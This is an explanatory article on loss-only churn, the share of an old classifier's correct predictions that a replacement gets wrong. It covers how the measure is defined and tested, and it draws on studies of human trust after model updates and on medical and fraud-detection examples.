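# Loss-only churn: limiting how many correct predictions are lost, region by region, when a classifier is replaced

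## What changes when one classifier replaces another?

When one machine-learning classifier replaces another, loss-only churn is the share of the old classifier's correct predictions that the new one gets wrong. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (Cotter, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a measure that engineers can limit during training, either across all the data or for one part at a time, such as the data from one country.

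A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into likely or unlikely to default. It learns from past examples, each with a label that gives the right answer. Engineers measure its accuracy, the fraction of cases it gets right, on a test set of labelled examples that were not used in training. A deployed model is a classifier whose predictions users or other software rely on.

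In this field, churn is the fraction of all examples on which the old and new classifiers give different predictions.

### Gains and losses

Suppose that a test set holds 1,000 cases and that there are two possible classes. The old classifier gets 800 cases right and the new one 850, so accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. Those two figures leave out which cases each classifier gets right. A two-by-two table supplies this:

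| | New classifier right | New classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old classifier right** | 750 | 50 (losses) | 800 |
| **Old classifier wrong** | 100 (gains) | 100 | 200 |
| **Total** | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The new classifier corrects 100 of the old one's errors and gets 50 cases wrong that the old one got right. Predictions differ on 150 of the 1,000 cases, so churn is 15%. With two classes, every changed prediction is either a gain or a loss. With three or more, both classifiers can be wrong about the same case but predict different classes, as Balachandran (2026) points out in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. Churn can then exceed gains and losses combined.

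Papers use different terms for gains and losses. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) calls them "positive flips" and "negative flips", and uses the software industry's term "regression" for the harm that losses do. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count gains and losses in the same way for new versions of language models.

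A short identity links the table to the accuracies. Let A be the old accuracy and B the new one, and let G and L be the gains and losses as fractions of all cases. The old classifier is right on the cases that both get right, plus the losses. The new classifier is right on those same shared cases, plus the gains. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared cases:

B − A = G − L

In the example, 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.10 − 0.05. The accuracies determine only the difference between gains and losses, not the size of either. The same increase could have come from 50 gains and no losses, for a churn of 5%, or from 200 gains and 150 losses, for a churn of 35%. Churn could not have been higher than 35%, because the old classifier made only 200 errors for the new one to correct. Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* that churn can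 never exceed the sum of the two error rates, here 20% plus 15%.

### Where churn comes from

Classifiers are routinely replaced. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, describe how new training data, improved features (the information a classifier takes as input) and perhaps a different type of model become available after the first launch, so a team ends up deploying a series of classifiers, each slightly better than the last. *The Challenger* (2025) analyses an organisation's choice of whether and when to switch from a model already in production to a rival that uses newly available features.

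A newly trained model does not have to be deployed. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026), a study of forecasting in crypto markets, tested a rule that allows each swap only when evidence from later data supports it. The rule avoided 414 of 528 proposed model changes and still gave better forecasts than replacing the model on a fixed schedule.

Some predictions change because new data and features let the classifier correct old errors, which is the purpose of the update. Others change by chance. A neural network starts training from random weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and processes the training examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models, often with almost the same accuracy. Researchers call the existence of many almost equally good models the Rashomon effect.

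Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how many predictions change when such a model is also given more data. For each of three datasets, which include credit and mortgage records, they trained one standard neural network on part of the data and another on all of it, then compared the two on held-out cases. Between 0.7% and 2.9% of predictions changed when the first network had seen 95% of the data, and 4.2% to 5.8% changed when it had seen half. The networks' average score for ranking cases correctly stayed at 0.89, so the extra data changed predictions without a visible improvement.

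Newer measurements of churn on smaller datasets are higher. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, retrained classifiers on nine chemistry datasets, each time on a different random resample of the same training data. Depending on the dataset, accuracy differed by an average of 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points between two retrainings, while 8.0% to 21.8% of the test predictions changed. This is a harsher test than adding a few new examples, because the training sets held only 304 to 4,658 examples and any two resamples shared only about 40% of them.

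In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On tabular data, the initial weights caused the most disagreement. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, up to about half of the test images received conflicting labels from some pair of networks with near-equal accuracy. That figure includes every image on which any two networks in the pool disagree, so it overstates the churn of a single replacement. It is better read as the share of predictions that depend on randomness in training.

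Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, found a similar spread in medicine. They trained 1,500 medical-imaging models, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of cases on which a group failed to agree ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. They also cite a rule of thumb that if the models' stated confidence matches how often they are right, the expected disagreement between two independently trained models roughly equals their error rate. By that rule, retraining an 80%-accurate two-class model from scratch, with no improvement in accuracy, would change about 20% of its predictions, with half of the changes being gains and half losses.

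Some updates churn less than this. Balachandran built 715 pairs of old and new models in which only the final stage changed. When he retrained that stage from a new random seed or stored its weights at lower precision, the median disagreement was zero to four decimal places. Disagreement reached 31% when he fine-tuned language models on classification tasks.

*Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) calls the avoidable part of churn "unnecessary churn". It consists of extra gains and losses that cancel each other out. In the 1,000-case example, the 50 losses cancel 50 of the gains, so 10 of the 15 points of churn are unnecessary. The rise in accuracy requires only the other 5 points.

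### What churn costs in testing

Losses can harm the people who relied on the old predictions, but Goh and colleagues were concerned about churn because it makes a new classifier expensive to test.

Goh and colleagues explain that a labelled test set becomes unreliable when it is reused to decide whether each new candidate should replace the current model. Deploying whichever model scores better favours models that happen to suit that test set. After many rounds, the deployed model fits the test set, and its score no longer shows how well it will do on new cases. Cormier and colleagues add that the test set may contain too few relevant cases. If a small change to one feature alters 0.1% of predictions, a test set of 10,000 cases will include only about 10 whose predictions change.

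Engineers therefore often use what Cotter and colleagues call a fresh test. They draw new, unlabelled examples, run both classifiers on them, and pay people to label only the examples on which the predictions differ. Running two classifiers is cheap, even on the billion examples that Cormier and colleagues mention, whereas human labels are expensive. Skipping the examples on which the classifiers agree doesn't affect the measured difference in accuracy, because two identical predictions are either both right or both wrong. McNemar's test of 1947, which *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes for classifiers, relies on the same fact and compares only the number of gains with the number of losses.

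In the 1,000-case example, a fresh test needs 150 labels instead of 1,000. With 5% churn, it would need 50. For a given sample size, the number of labels needed is proportional to churn.

High churn also makes each label less informative about which model is better. Goh and colleagues illustrate this with a deployed model that is 70% accurate and a candidate that is 75% accurate. In the best case, the two differ on 5% of examples and the candidate is right on all of them, so about a dozen labels establish with 95% confidence that the candidate is better. In the worst case, the accuracy gain is the same, but only the candidate is right on 30% of examples and only the old model is right on 25%. The models then differ on 55% of examples, and the candidate is right on 30 out of every 55 of those. Distinguishing that rate from 50% takes closer to 1,000 labels.

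The usual summary of a fresh test is the win-loss ratio, the number of gains divided by the number of losses (a "win" here is a gain). In the 1,000-case example it is 100 to 50, or 2. Cormier and colleagues calculated how high the ratio must be for a test to succeed. Their figures use the conventional 5% significance level, and the last column gives the true ratio at which a random sample of disagreements has a 95% chance of passing:

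| Disagreements labelled | Gains needed among them | True win-loss ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 26.2 |
| 100 | 59 | 1.97 |
| 1,000 | 527 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 1.07 |

A ratio of 2 is just high enough for the second row, so about 100 labels would probably be enough for the 1,000-case example. With the same accuracies but 200 gains and 150 losses, the ratio would be 1.33 and 100 labels would not be enough.

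Real updates can do worse than that. Cormier and colleagues retrained three types of model on three public datasets, adding examples and features each time, and found win-loss ratios between 0.95 and 1.71. In one case, accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.1% with a ratio of 1.35, and there was a 42% chance of confirming the improvement with 100 labels. When they trained the new model to stay closer to the old one, churn fell by 30%, accuracy was the same, and the chance of confirming the improvement rose to 87%.

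Low churn makes a difference in accuracy easier to detect, even when a team labels its whole test set. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example in which one model is 2 points more accurate than another and the two agree on 90% of cases, so the better model gains 6% of cases and loses 4%. A test set of 500 cases is too small to detect the difference reliably, and even 2,000 cases give slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting it. If the models agreed on 97.5% of cases, 500 cases would be enough.

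Balachandran's method is a recent form of the fresh test. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the churn, so if unlabelled data show that the two models disagree on less than 1% of cases, a team that tolerates a 1-point fall can approve the update without labels. Otherwise, the team labels randomly chosen disagreements until the evidence is sufficient. In replayed tests of harmless updates, 56% needed no labels. Those with more than about 1% disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the labelled cases were drawn from all cases. The guarantee holds only if the choice of what to label does not depend on the outcome. This condition is easy to break in practice, for example by labelling a case because a user complained about it.

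Labelling only the disagreements does not always show which classifier has the higher F1, a score that combines how many of the true positives a classifier finds with how many of its positive predictions are correct. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) explains that F1 depends partly on cases that both classifiers get right. The paper's tests still needed only about 75 labels on average, compared with 500 for full labelling, if a difference of 0.01 in F1 does not matter.

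Since churn takes so much work to test, Goh and colleagues proposed limiting it directly, by training the new classifier under a cap on how many of the old predictions it may change. This cap needs no labels, but it counts gains and losses alike. Accuracy cannot rise by more than the churn, so a 3% cap would rule out the 5-point improvement in the 1,000-case example, even in the version with no losses. Cotter and colleagues proposed loss-only churn for this reason. It lets the new classifier correct as many old errors as it can, but it requires labelled examples, because only a label can show whether a changed prediction used to be right.

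## Why does losing a correct prediction hurt people if accuracy rises?

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) argue for preserving a classifier's correct predictions when it gives advice and a person decides whether to take it. After months of use, people learn which kinds of case the classifier usually gets right. They accept its advice on those cases without checking and use their own judgement on the rest. Suppose a more accurate classifier replaces it, but some of the new classifier's errors fall on the kinds of case that people trusted. They keep accepting the advice and make mistakes they would not have made before the update.

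In one example, a doctor decides which patients need a costly support programme after leaving hospital. She uses a classifier that predicts with 95% accuracy who will be readmitted, and over a year she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then deploys a classifier that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and makes wrong decisions about some of them.

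For a single user, an update is safe in this sense if every correct prediction the user trusted stays correct. Developers with thousands of users cannot track what each one trusts, so Bansal and colleagues also propose a stricter standard, under which every prediction the old classifier got right stays correct. Loss-only churn measures how far an update falls short of this standard.

### An experiment that moved the errors

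Bansal and colleagues tested the argument with an online game, which they also describe in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. They could accept the advice or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned them nothing. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice.

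The true answers were random, so nobody could learn to judge the objects unaided. Workers could only learn when Marvin was wrong, which depended on a rule about the objects' visible features. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square. At first Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every answer earned nothing on average and had to learn the rule to make money.

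After 75 of the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, Marvin now failed on only some of the objects it used to get wrong, for example small blue squares instead of all blue squares, so no correct predictions were lost. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right. The workers without losses scored higher than they would have with no update. Those with losses scored lower than workers who kept the less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new rule. Their scores fell after the update and then levelled off.

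The comparison between these two groups is convincing because accuracy rose equally for both and both new rules involved three features. The comparison with no update is less convincing because the old rule involved only two features. The researchers found that workers learn simpler rules more easily, so the added complexity may explain part of the fall.

The game's payments also help to show which users a loss hurts. The table applies them to the earlier 1,000-case example, in which accuracy rises from 80% to 85% with 50 losses and 100 gains:

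| How the user treats the advice | Earnings with old classifier | Earnings with new classifier, same habits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it only on old wins | $32 | $22 |
| Accepts it on every case | $0 | $10 |
| Never accepts it | $0 | $0 |

The user who knew the old classifier perfectly at first earns $10 less per 1,000 cases after the update. Each lost correct prediction costs her 20 cents, because she misses the 4 cents she used to earn and pays a 16-cent penalty. The 100 newly correct predictions bring her nothing at first, because she still works those cases out for herself. Once she has learned the new pattern, she will earn $34 per 1,000 cases, $2 more than before the update. She will therefore need 5,000 cases at the new rate to make up for every 1,000 she handled with her old habits.

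A user who accepts every prediction benefits immediately from the higher accuracy, and someone who starts after the update has no habits to unlearn. The trust argument is about a temporary harm, mainly to people who had learned to use the old classifier well.

The game made this kind of learning unusually easy because the errors followed a simple rule and players saw the result of every decision immediately. But the size of the change was not unrealistically large. Bansal and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new classifiers ranked cases by risk better but lost between 24% and 60% of the correct predictions of the old ones. Losses are probably smaller when the old classifier was trained on more than 200 examples.

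### Do later studies agree?

Later user studies have mostly tested single steps of the argument. They support the claim that people follow bad advice after a classifier changes, but give less support to the claim that people know in detail where a classifier can be trusted.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy after only a few exchanges, in which they learned the correct answer each time. The paper notes that feedback this fast may be the exception, since the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear. When feedback is slow, people form less precise habits, which leaves less for an update to disrupt, but they also take longer to discover that an update has made those habits unsafe.

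People's first impressions of an AI also carry over to later tasks. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next task with an estimate 3 points higher. The AI's actual accuracy had no separate effect once the researchers took these beliefs into account. The experiment changed the task, not the AI, so it is only indirect evidence about model updates.

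People may not notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with the help of face recognition. Each person did eight searches, and the software randomly used an old or a new recognition model for each one. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous search, participants were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. The new model was much better on its own, but participants found only slightly more of the available matches with it, 63% compared with 56%. They had no time to build trust in either model, so the result shows how a better model affects newcomers.

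The same researchers then followed ten experienced users of a photo-identification website who could switch between the two models. Seven generally preferred the new one, but one user reported that it did not return a face the old model had ranked second. This loss occurred in real use but was harmless because the user could still switch back to the old model.

A chess experiment provides the clearest recent evidence that people make mistakes by following an adviser that has changed. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed the experiment, in which people made 30 decisions with AI advice. For one group, the advice was right 80% of the time for 20 rounds and then 20% of the time. The share of good final moves fell from 70% in the ten rounds before the change to 21% in the five rounds after it, then recovered to 33% in the last five. The advice caused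 this fall, because the moves players chose before seeing it did not get worse to the same extent. Of the 48 players whose recovery Liu could assess, only 4 got back to 90% of their earlier level.

This was a collapse in quality, not an update that raised accuracy, but something similar can happen inside one region. Someone who handles only cases from a region with heavy losses gets good advice before the update and bad advice after it, whatever happens to accuracy elsewhere.

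Liu's other data reveal a weakness in the trust argument. In an experiment on judging art, wrong advice misled about 33% of the people who had been right at first, while correct advice corrected about 31% of those who had been wrong. If people respond to advice in the same way on every case, each loss therefore removes about a third of a correct decision and each gain adds about the same amount, so a more accurate classifier is better for its users from the start. The corresponding figures for 223 participants with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology were 15% and 10%. Losses do more harm than gains do good only when people trust a classifier more on some kinds of case than on others. The game by Bansal and colleagues is the only one of these experiments designed around that kind of trust.

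Questionnaires about trust cannot establish whether losing correct predictions hurts people. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) had people judge whether mushrooms were poisonous and whether borrowers would default. Partway through, they changed the AI's explanations but kept its recommendations the same. When participants had some knowledge of the subject, their stated trust rose or fell depending on whether the new explanations matched it. Yet Wang and Yin found no reliable change in how often participants followed the advice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites similar evidence from Zhang and colleagues that users often keep trusting an AI after an update has made it worse.

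### Software that depends on a classifier

Programs also rely on classifiers, and a program with fixed rules does not adjust when the classifier is replaced. It keeps making the new mistakes until someone notices and rewrites it.

*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that checks receipts for fraud. A classifier reads the characters on each receipt, and a separate program searches for known fake company names, such as "G00gle" with two zeros. If a new classifier reads those zeros as letters, the program receives the genuine name and doesn't flag the receipt.

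In a simulated update, the new classifier had five times as many training images as the old one, but a quarter of the labels for easily confused characters, such as zero and the letter o, were wrong. Accuracy rose from 64% to 77%, but the new classifier got 11% of the images the old one had classified correctly wrong. These losses were concentrated in a few characters. Accuracy fell from 89% to 10% on the digit zero, and from 79% to 21% on the capital Z, even though the faulty labels did not involve Z.

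To estimate the effect on the fraud check, Srivastava and colleagues multiplied together the classifier's accuracy on each character of a fake name. This gives the chance of reading the whole name correctly, and the remainder is the chance of missing the fraud:

| Fake name | Chance of missing it, old classifier | Chance of missing it, new classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nlke | 55% | 86% |
| G00gle | 85% | 99% |
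| ZUP | 49% | 85% |

The calculation assumes that errors on different characters are independent and that one misread character makes the check fail. The character accuracies are measured, but the fraud department is a hypothetical example.

Losses can come from a change of random seed as well as from faulty labels. Srivastava and colleagues trained pairs of simple credit-risk classifiers on identical data, varying only the seed. On average, the second classifier in a pair lost 5.5% of the first one's correct predictions.

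Losses can also go unnoticed when they fall in a group that nobody is monitoring. In a test on film reviews, the researchers reversed many of the training labels for reviews that contained the word "comedy". At some levels of this noise, the new classifier was more accurate on both positive and negative reviews but less accurate on comedy reviews. With 47% of the comedy labels reversed, comedy reviews made up about 60% of the losses, compared with 20% when the labels were correct. Eyuboglu et al. (2024) describe a similar risk, that an update to a commercial image-recognition service could make it worse on the historic photographs in a newspaper's archive.

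Newly correct predictions can also break software. Suppose a program reverses the old classifier's answers for a group of cases that the classifier usually gets wrong. When a new classifier gets those cases right, the program reverses the correct answers and makes them wrong. A limit on loss-only churn does not prevent this.

Srivastava and colleagues add that losses on a test set may never matter, because some test cases rarely occur in real use. When little is at stake, it can also be sensible to accept losses in return for higher accuracy.

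### A medical case

Hospitals update classifiers whose errors can be far more serious. Epic, which makes hospital record software, has a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Tens of thousands of US clinicians use the model, which was updated after reports that it performed poorly (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023, *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*).

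In a similar task, Ötles and colleagues used the first 48 hours of records from 8,577 intensive-care patients to predict which of them would die in hospital. Clinicians often use risk scores to decide which patients to see first, so the researchers looked at pairs of patients in which one died and the other survived. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient who died the higher risk. Updates trained in the usual way lost about 5% of the pairs that the old model had ranked correctly. Updates trained to avoid such losses lost about 3%, without a statistically significant fall in overall ranking quality.

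The idea that the lost pairs would harm patients is an assumption. No clinicians took part in the study, and Ötles and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how their measure relates to what clinicians expect of a model. A patient would be harmed only if a clinician knew which patients the old model ranked well, relied on that knowledge after the update, and gave worse care as a result.

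*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) makes the ethical case that doctors face this risk. Hatherley imagines a doctor who enters the same details for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets different diagnoses. The doctor cannot tell whether the change is an improvement, and may accept the new diagnosis simply because it comes from the newer version. Hatherley expects the problem to be worst for doctors who know the old system well and trust it.

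Hatherley also considers the objection that colleagues change their minds and medical guidelines change, and nobody thinks they should stop. He replies that a colleague can explain a change of mind, while a classifier cannot, and that one classifier can affect millions of decisions. The reply is weaker for guidelines, which doctors may follow without knowing the reasons behind them. Hatherley accepts that unexplained changes to guidelines also do damage, and mentions the confusion over protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. His argument supports explaining updates to doctors more directly than it supports keeping old predictions.

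### Do people whom the old classifier served well have a stronger claim?

In the hospital examples, the doctor trusts the classifier, but the patient suffers from its error. An elderly patient who arrives after the update never benefited from the old classifier. The doctor's misplaced trust explains why nobody catches the error, but it does not give this patient a stronger claim to a correct prediction than a younger patient whose prediction the old classifier would have got wrong.

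Other people deal with the same classifier repeatedly and plan around it. A shopkeeper whose emails have always passed a spam filter may depend on email to reach customers, and would be harmed if a new filter blocked it. But another shopkeeper, whose legitimate emails the old filter always blocked, has had that problem for years. The first shopkeeper's reliance is a good reason to provide advance warning and time to adapt, but a weak reason to make the second wait indefinitely for a filter that lets their emails through.

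Loss-only churn does not limit gains, so this conflict arises only when correcting errors for one group means losing correct predictions in another. The measure also counts all losses equally, whether the new error is a missed death or an unnecessary check, and whether or not anyone relied on the old prediction. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) addresses differences in reliance by fitting each update to an individual user, and the benefits varied widely between users.

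Separate limits for each region can keep losses from falling mostly on people whom the old classifier already served badly. Suppose two regions have 1,000 cases each, and the old classifier gets 900 right in one and 600 in the other. A single 5% limit across both allows 75 losses, all of which could fall in the second region, which would then lose 12.5% of its correct predictions. With a 5% limit in each region, the second region can lose at most 30 and the first at most 45. The second region keeps at least 95% of its correct predictions, but the limit doesn't require the new classifier to fix any of the 400 errors the old one made there.

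## How is the fraction of lost correct predictions defined?

Cotter and colleagues define loss-only churn for classifiers that sort examples into two classes, positive and negative, such as spam and not spam. They write y for an example's true label and h for the old classifier's prediction, and each is 1 for positive or −1 for negative. D is the whole set of labelled examples, and square brackets select a subset. For example, D[h = 1, y = 1] is the set of positive examples that the old classifier got right.

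The new classifier enters the formula through two counts. For any set S, c⁺(S) is the number of examples in S that it predicts to be positive, and c⁻(S) is the number it predicts to be negative. The number of losses is then:

losses = c⁺(D[h = −1, y = −1]) + c⁻(D[h = 1, y = 1])

The first term counts negative examples that the old classifier labeled correctly and the new one labels positive. The second counts positive examples that the old classifier labeled correctly and the new one labels negative.

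Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier example are emails. The old filter let through 500 legitimate emails and blocked 300 spam emails, so it made 800 correct predictions. If the new filter blocks 30 of those 500 and lets through 20 of those 300, it has 50 losses. The labels and the old filter's predictions determine both sets of emails before training starts, so only the new filter's predictions can change the number of losses.

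### Two divisors

Cotter and colleagues divide the number of lost correct predictions by two different totals in the same paper. Their list of metrics and their experiment with a 5% limit in each region use |D[h = y]|, the number of examples that the old classifier got right. But their general formula for the limit is losses ≤ κ|D|, where κ is the limit and |D| is the number of all examples.

In the email example, 50 losses are 6.25% of the 800 old correct predictions and 5% of the 1,000 emails, so the new filter breaks a 5% limit under the first definition but just meets it under the second. Dividing the second figure by the old accuracy gives the first (5% / 0.8 = 6.25%).

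The difference is larger when the old classifier is less accurate. The search-result filter that Cotter and colleagues wanted to replace was wrong on 39.72% of test examples. For that filter, a limit of 5% of old correct predictions would allow losses on about 3% of all examples. A limit of 5% of all examples would allow the loss of about 8.3% of the old correct predictions.

Dividing by all examples also gives the weakest protection where the old classifier was least accurate. In the earlier example, the old classifier got 900 of 1,000 cases right in one region and 600 of 1,000 in the other. A limit of 5% of all examples allows 50 losses in each region, which is 5.6% of the correct predictions in the first and 8.3% in the second. Dividing by the old classifier's correct predictions gives both regions the same proportional protection, and it measures the loss that matters to users who relied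 on those predictions.

### Other names for the same measure

Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility score as the share of old correct predictions that the new classifier keeps. It equals one minus loss-only churn, so it is 750/800, or 93.75%, in the email example. Under this formula, the score is 0 only when the new classifier loses every old correct prediction. They also say it is 0 if all the new classifier's errors are new, but this does not follow. If the new filter corrected all 200 of the old filter's errors, its 50 remaining errors would all be new, and the score would still be 93.75%.

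Most later papers call a loss a negative flip, but they use different divisors to calculate the negative flip rate. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, divide losses by all examples, and *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* follows them. Sheng and Lu use the same name for losses divided by the number of predictions that were correct before the replacement, as does *RAGFlip* (2026), which studies how replacing the search component of a question-answering system affects individual queries.

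Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, divide losses by all examples and call the result "relevant churn". The table gives the value of each measure in the email example:

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-only churn, by old correct predictions | 50 / 800 | 6.25% |
| Loss-only churn, by all examples | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
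| Compatibility score | 750 / 800 | 93.75% |
| Negative flip rate, by all examples | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Negative flip rate, by old correct predictions | 50 / 800 | 6.25% |
| Relevant churn | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Relative negative flip rate | 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.15) | 41.7% |

The last row gives the relative rate, which Yan and colleagues introduced to compare datasets of different difficulty. It is the negative flip rate divided by the rate expected if the two classifiers made their errors independently. Under independence, the new filter would be wrong on 15% of the 80% of emails that the old one got right, or 12% of all emails. The actual figure is 5%, so the relative rate is about 42%. The relative rate also equals loss-only churn divided by the new classifier's error rate.

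Yan and colleagues trained the same type of image classifier twice on each of two photo collections. The negative flip rate was 6.44% on ImageNet, where both versions were wrong about 30% of the time, and 7.77% on iNaturalist, where both were wrong about 41% of the time. The relative rates were proportionally much closer, at 30% and 32%, so the higher error rate explains most of the difference. Dividing by the old version's correct predictions instead gives loss-only churn of 9.2% on ImageNet and 13.1% on iNaturalist.

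The same kind of limit can apply to changes other than replacing a classifier. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) starts with a model that answers questions about images and gives it the option to decline. A correct answer is lost only when the model declines a question it would have answered correctly. The paper also describes earlier work on model updates by Xie and colleagues, which limited the negative flip rate to either zero or a chosen constant.

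### What accuracy and churn reveal

A team often knows how accurate a new classifier is before it knows how many correct predictions were lost. As before, let A be the old accuracy, B the new accuracy, and G and L the gains and losses as fractions of all examples. Every loss is an example that the old classifier got right, so L cannot exceed A. Every loss is also an error by the new classifier, so L cannot exceed 1 − B. The identity B − A = G − L sets a minimum, because G cannot be negative and L must therefore be at least A − B. Together, these give:

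max(0, A − B) ≤ L ≤ min(A, 1 − B)

In the email example, accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, so L can be anything from 0 to 15%. That is 0 to 18.75% of the old filter's correct predictions, so the two accuracies are not enough to determine whether the new filter meets a 5% limit.

Accuracy is enough to answer that question only when it is sufficiently low or high. A 5% limit requires the new filter to keep at least 760 of the 800 old correct predictions, which is impossible if its accuracy is below 76%. If its accuracy is at least 96%, it makes at most 40 errors and must meet the limit.

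Yan and colleagues found that replacing AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, with the much more accurate ResNet-152 still lost correct predictions on about 3% of all images. They also point out that a copy of the old model would lose none, but it wouldn't improve accuracy either.

Knowing the churn as well gives the exact answer when there are two classes, because churn is then G + L. Subtracting B − A = G − L leaves 2L, and therefore:

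L = (churn − (B − A)) / 2

For the email example, this is (0.15 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.05.

With three or more classes, some changed predictions replace one wrong answer with another, so the formula gives only the maximum possible L. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate but disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Yan and colleagues assumed that half of these disagreements were losses, which gives a negative flip rate of 5.2%. The images belong to 1,000 classes, so some disagreements were probably between two wrong answers, which would make the true rate lower.

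### Which labels are needed?

Without labels, a team can measure churn but not the change in accuracy. Churn still gives a maximum for L, because every loss is a changed prediction. If the team has good reason to believe that accuracy has not fallen, it can lower that maximum to half the churn, because there would be at least as many gains as losses. In the email example, the two maximums are 15% and 7.5%, and the true value of L is 5%.

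These maximums are sometimes enough to approve an update. If the old classifier is 80% accurate, a limit of 5% of its correct predictions allows losses on up to 4% of all examples. The new classifier is therefore guaranteed to meet the limit if churn is at most 4%, or at most 8% if accuracy has not fallen. If churn is higher, the team needs labels to check whether the new classifier meets the limit.

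In the email example, a fresh test labels only the emails on which the filters disagree, which is enough to find all 50 losses. This gives losses as a share of all emails, but not as a share of the old filter's correct predictions, because most of those are among the 850 unlabelled emails on which the filters agree.

The team can estimate the old filter's accuracy from a separate random sample of labelled emails. It can also get an upper bound on that accuracy from the fresh test. The 100 gains were errors by the old filter, so the old filter got at most 900 emails right, and the 50 losses are at least 5.6% of its correct predictions. The fresh test alone is therefore enough to show that the new filter breaks a 5% limit.

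Training under a loss-only limit also depends on accurate labels, because a wrong label can make an old error look like a correct prediction.

### Protecting a group's accuracy instead

Cotter and colleagues also propose a requirement called "not worse off", under which the new classifier must be at least as accurate as the old one in every group. Their example is a new driving test that is better than a written test at judging whether people who cannot read are safe drivers. The new test must not be less accurate for other groups, such as teenagers and senior citizens. They applied the requirement in ten regions to a Google classifier that predicts whether a user's search query is for a map.

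This protects the accuracy of the group but not its individual correct predictions. Any number of losses is acceptable if there are at least as many gains, or in other words if the group's win-loss ratio is at least 1. The table shows how the two requirements differ for a group of 1,000 cases, of which the old classifier got 800 right:

| Losses | Gains | New accuracy | Not worse off? | Within a 5% loss-only limit? |
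|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 80% | Yes | No (18.75%) |
| 50 | 100 | 85% | Yes | No (6.25%) |
| 40 | 0 | 76% | No | Yes (5%) |
| 30 | 100 | 87% | Yes | Yes (3.75%) |

The third row shows that accuracy can fall even when loss-only churn stays within its limit. Only a limit of zero would guarantee that no group is worse off. A team that wants to protect both accuracy and individual correct predictions can impose a requirement on each.

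A third requirement, "no lost benefits", applies when a positive prediction brings something valuable, such as a loan. Each group must receive positive predictions at least as often as it did from the old classifier. Checking this requires no labels, but the new classifier could meet the requirement while rejecting everyone in a group whom the old one approved, as long as it approved as many others in that group.

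### What a count of losses leaves out

The measure counts all losses equally, regardless of how clear-cut the right answer was. In Cotter and colleagues' search-result experiment, the original labels were graded from −1 to 1, but the researchers converted them into two classes before training, so a loss on a borderline result counted as much as a loss on a clear-cut one. Goh and colleagues proposed requiring high accuracy on a small separate set of "egregious examples" that the classifier should never get wrong, which is a partial remedy.

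A change in confidence counts only if it changes the predicted class. If a two-class model's estimated probability for the correct class falls from 95% to 51%, its prediction is still correct, but a fall from 51% to 49% makes the prediction wrong and counts as a loss. Adam and colleagues contrast this "hard" way of counting with a "soft" measure of churn, which compares the probabilities themselves.

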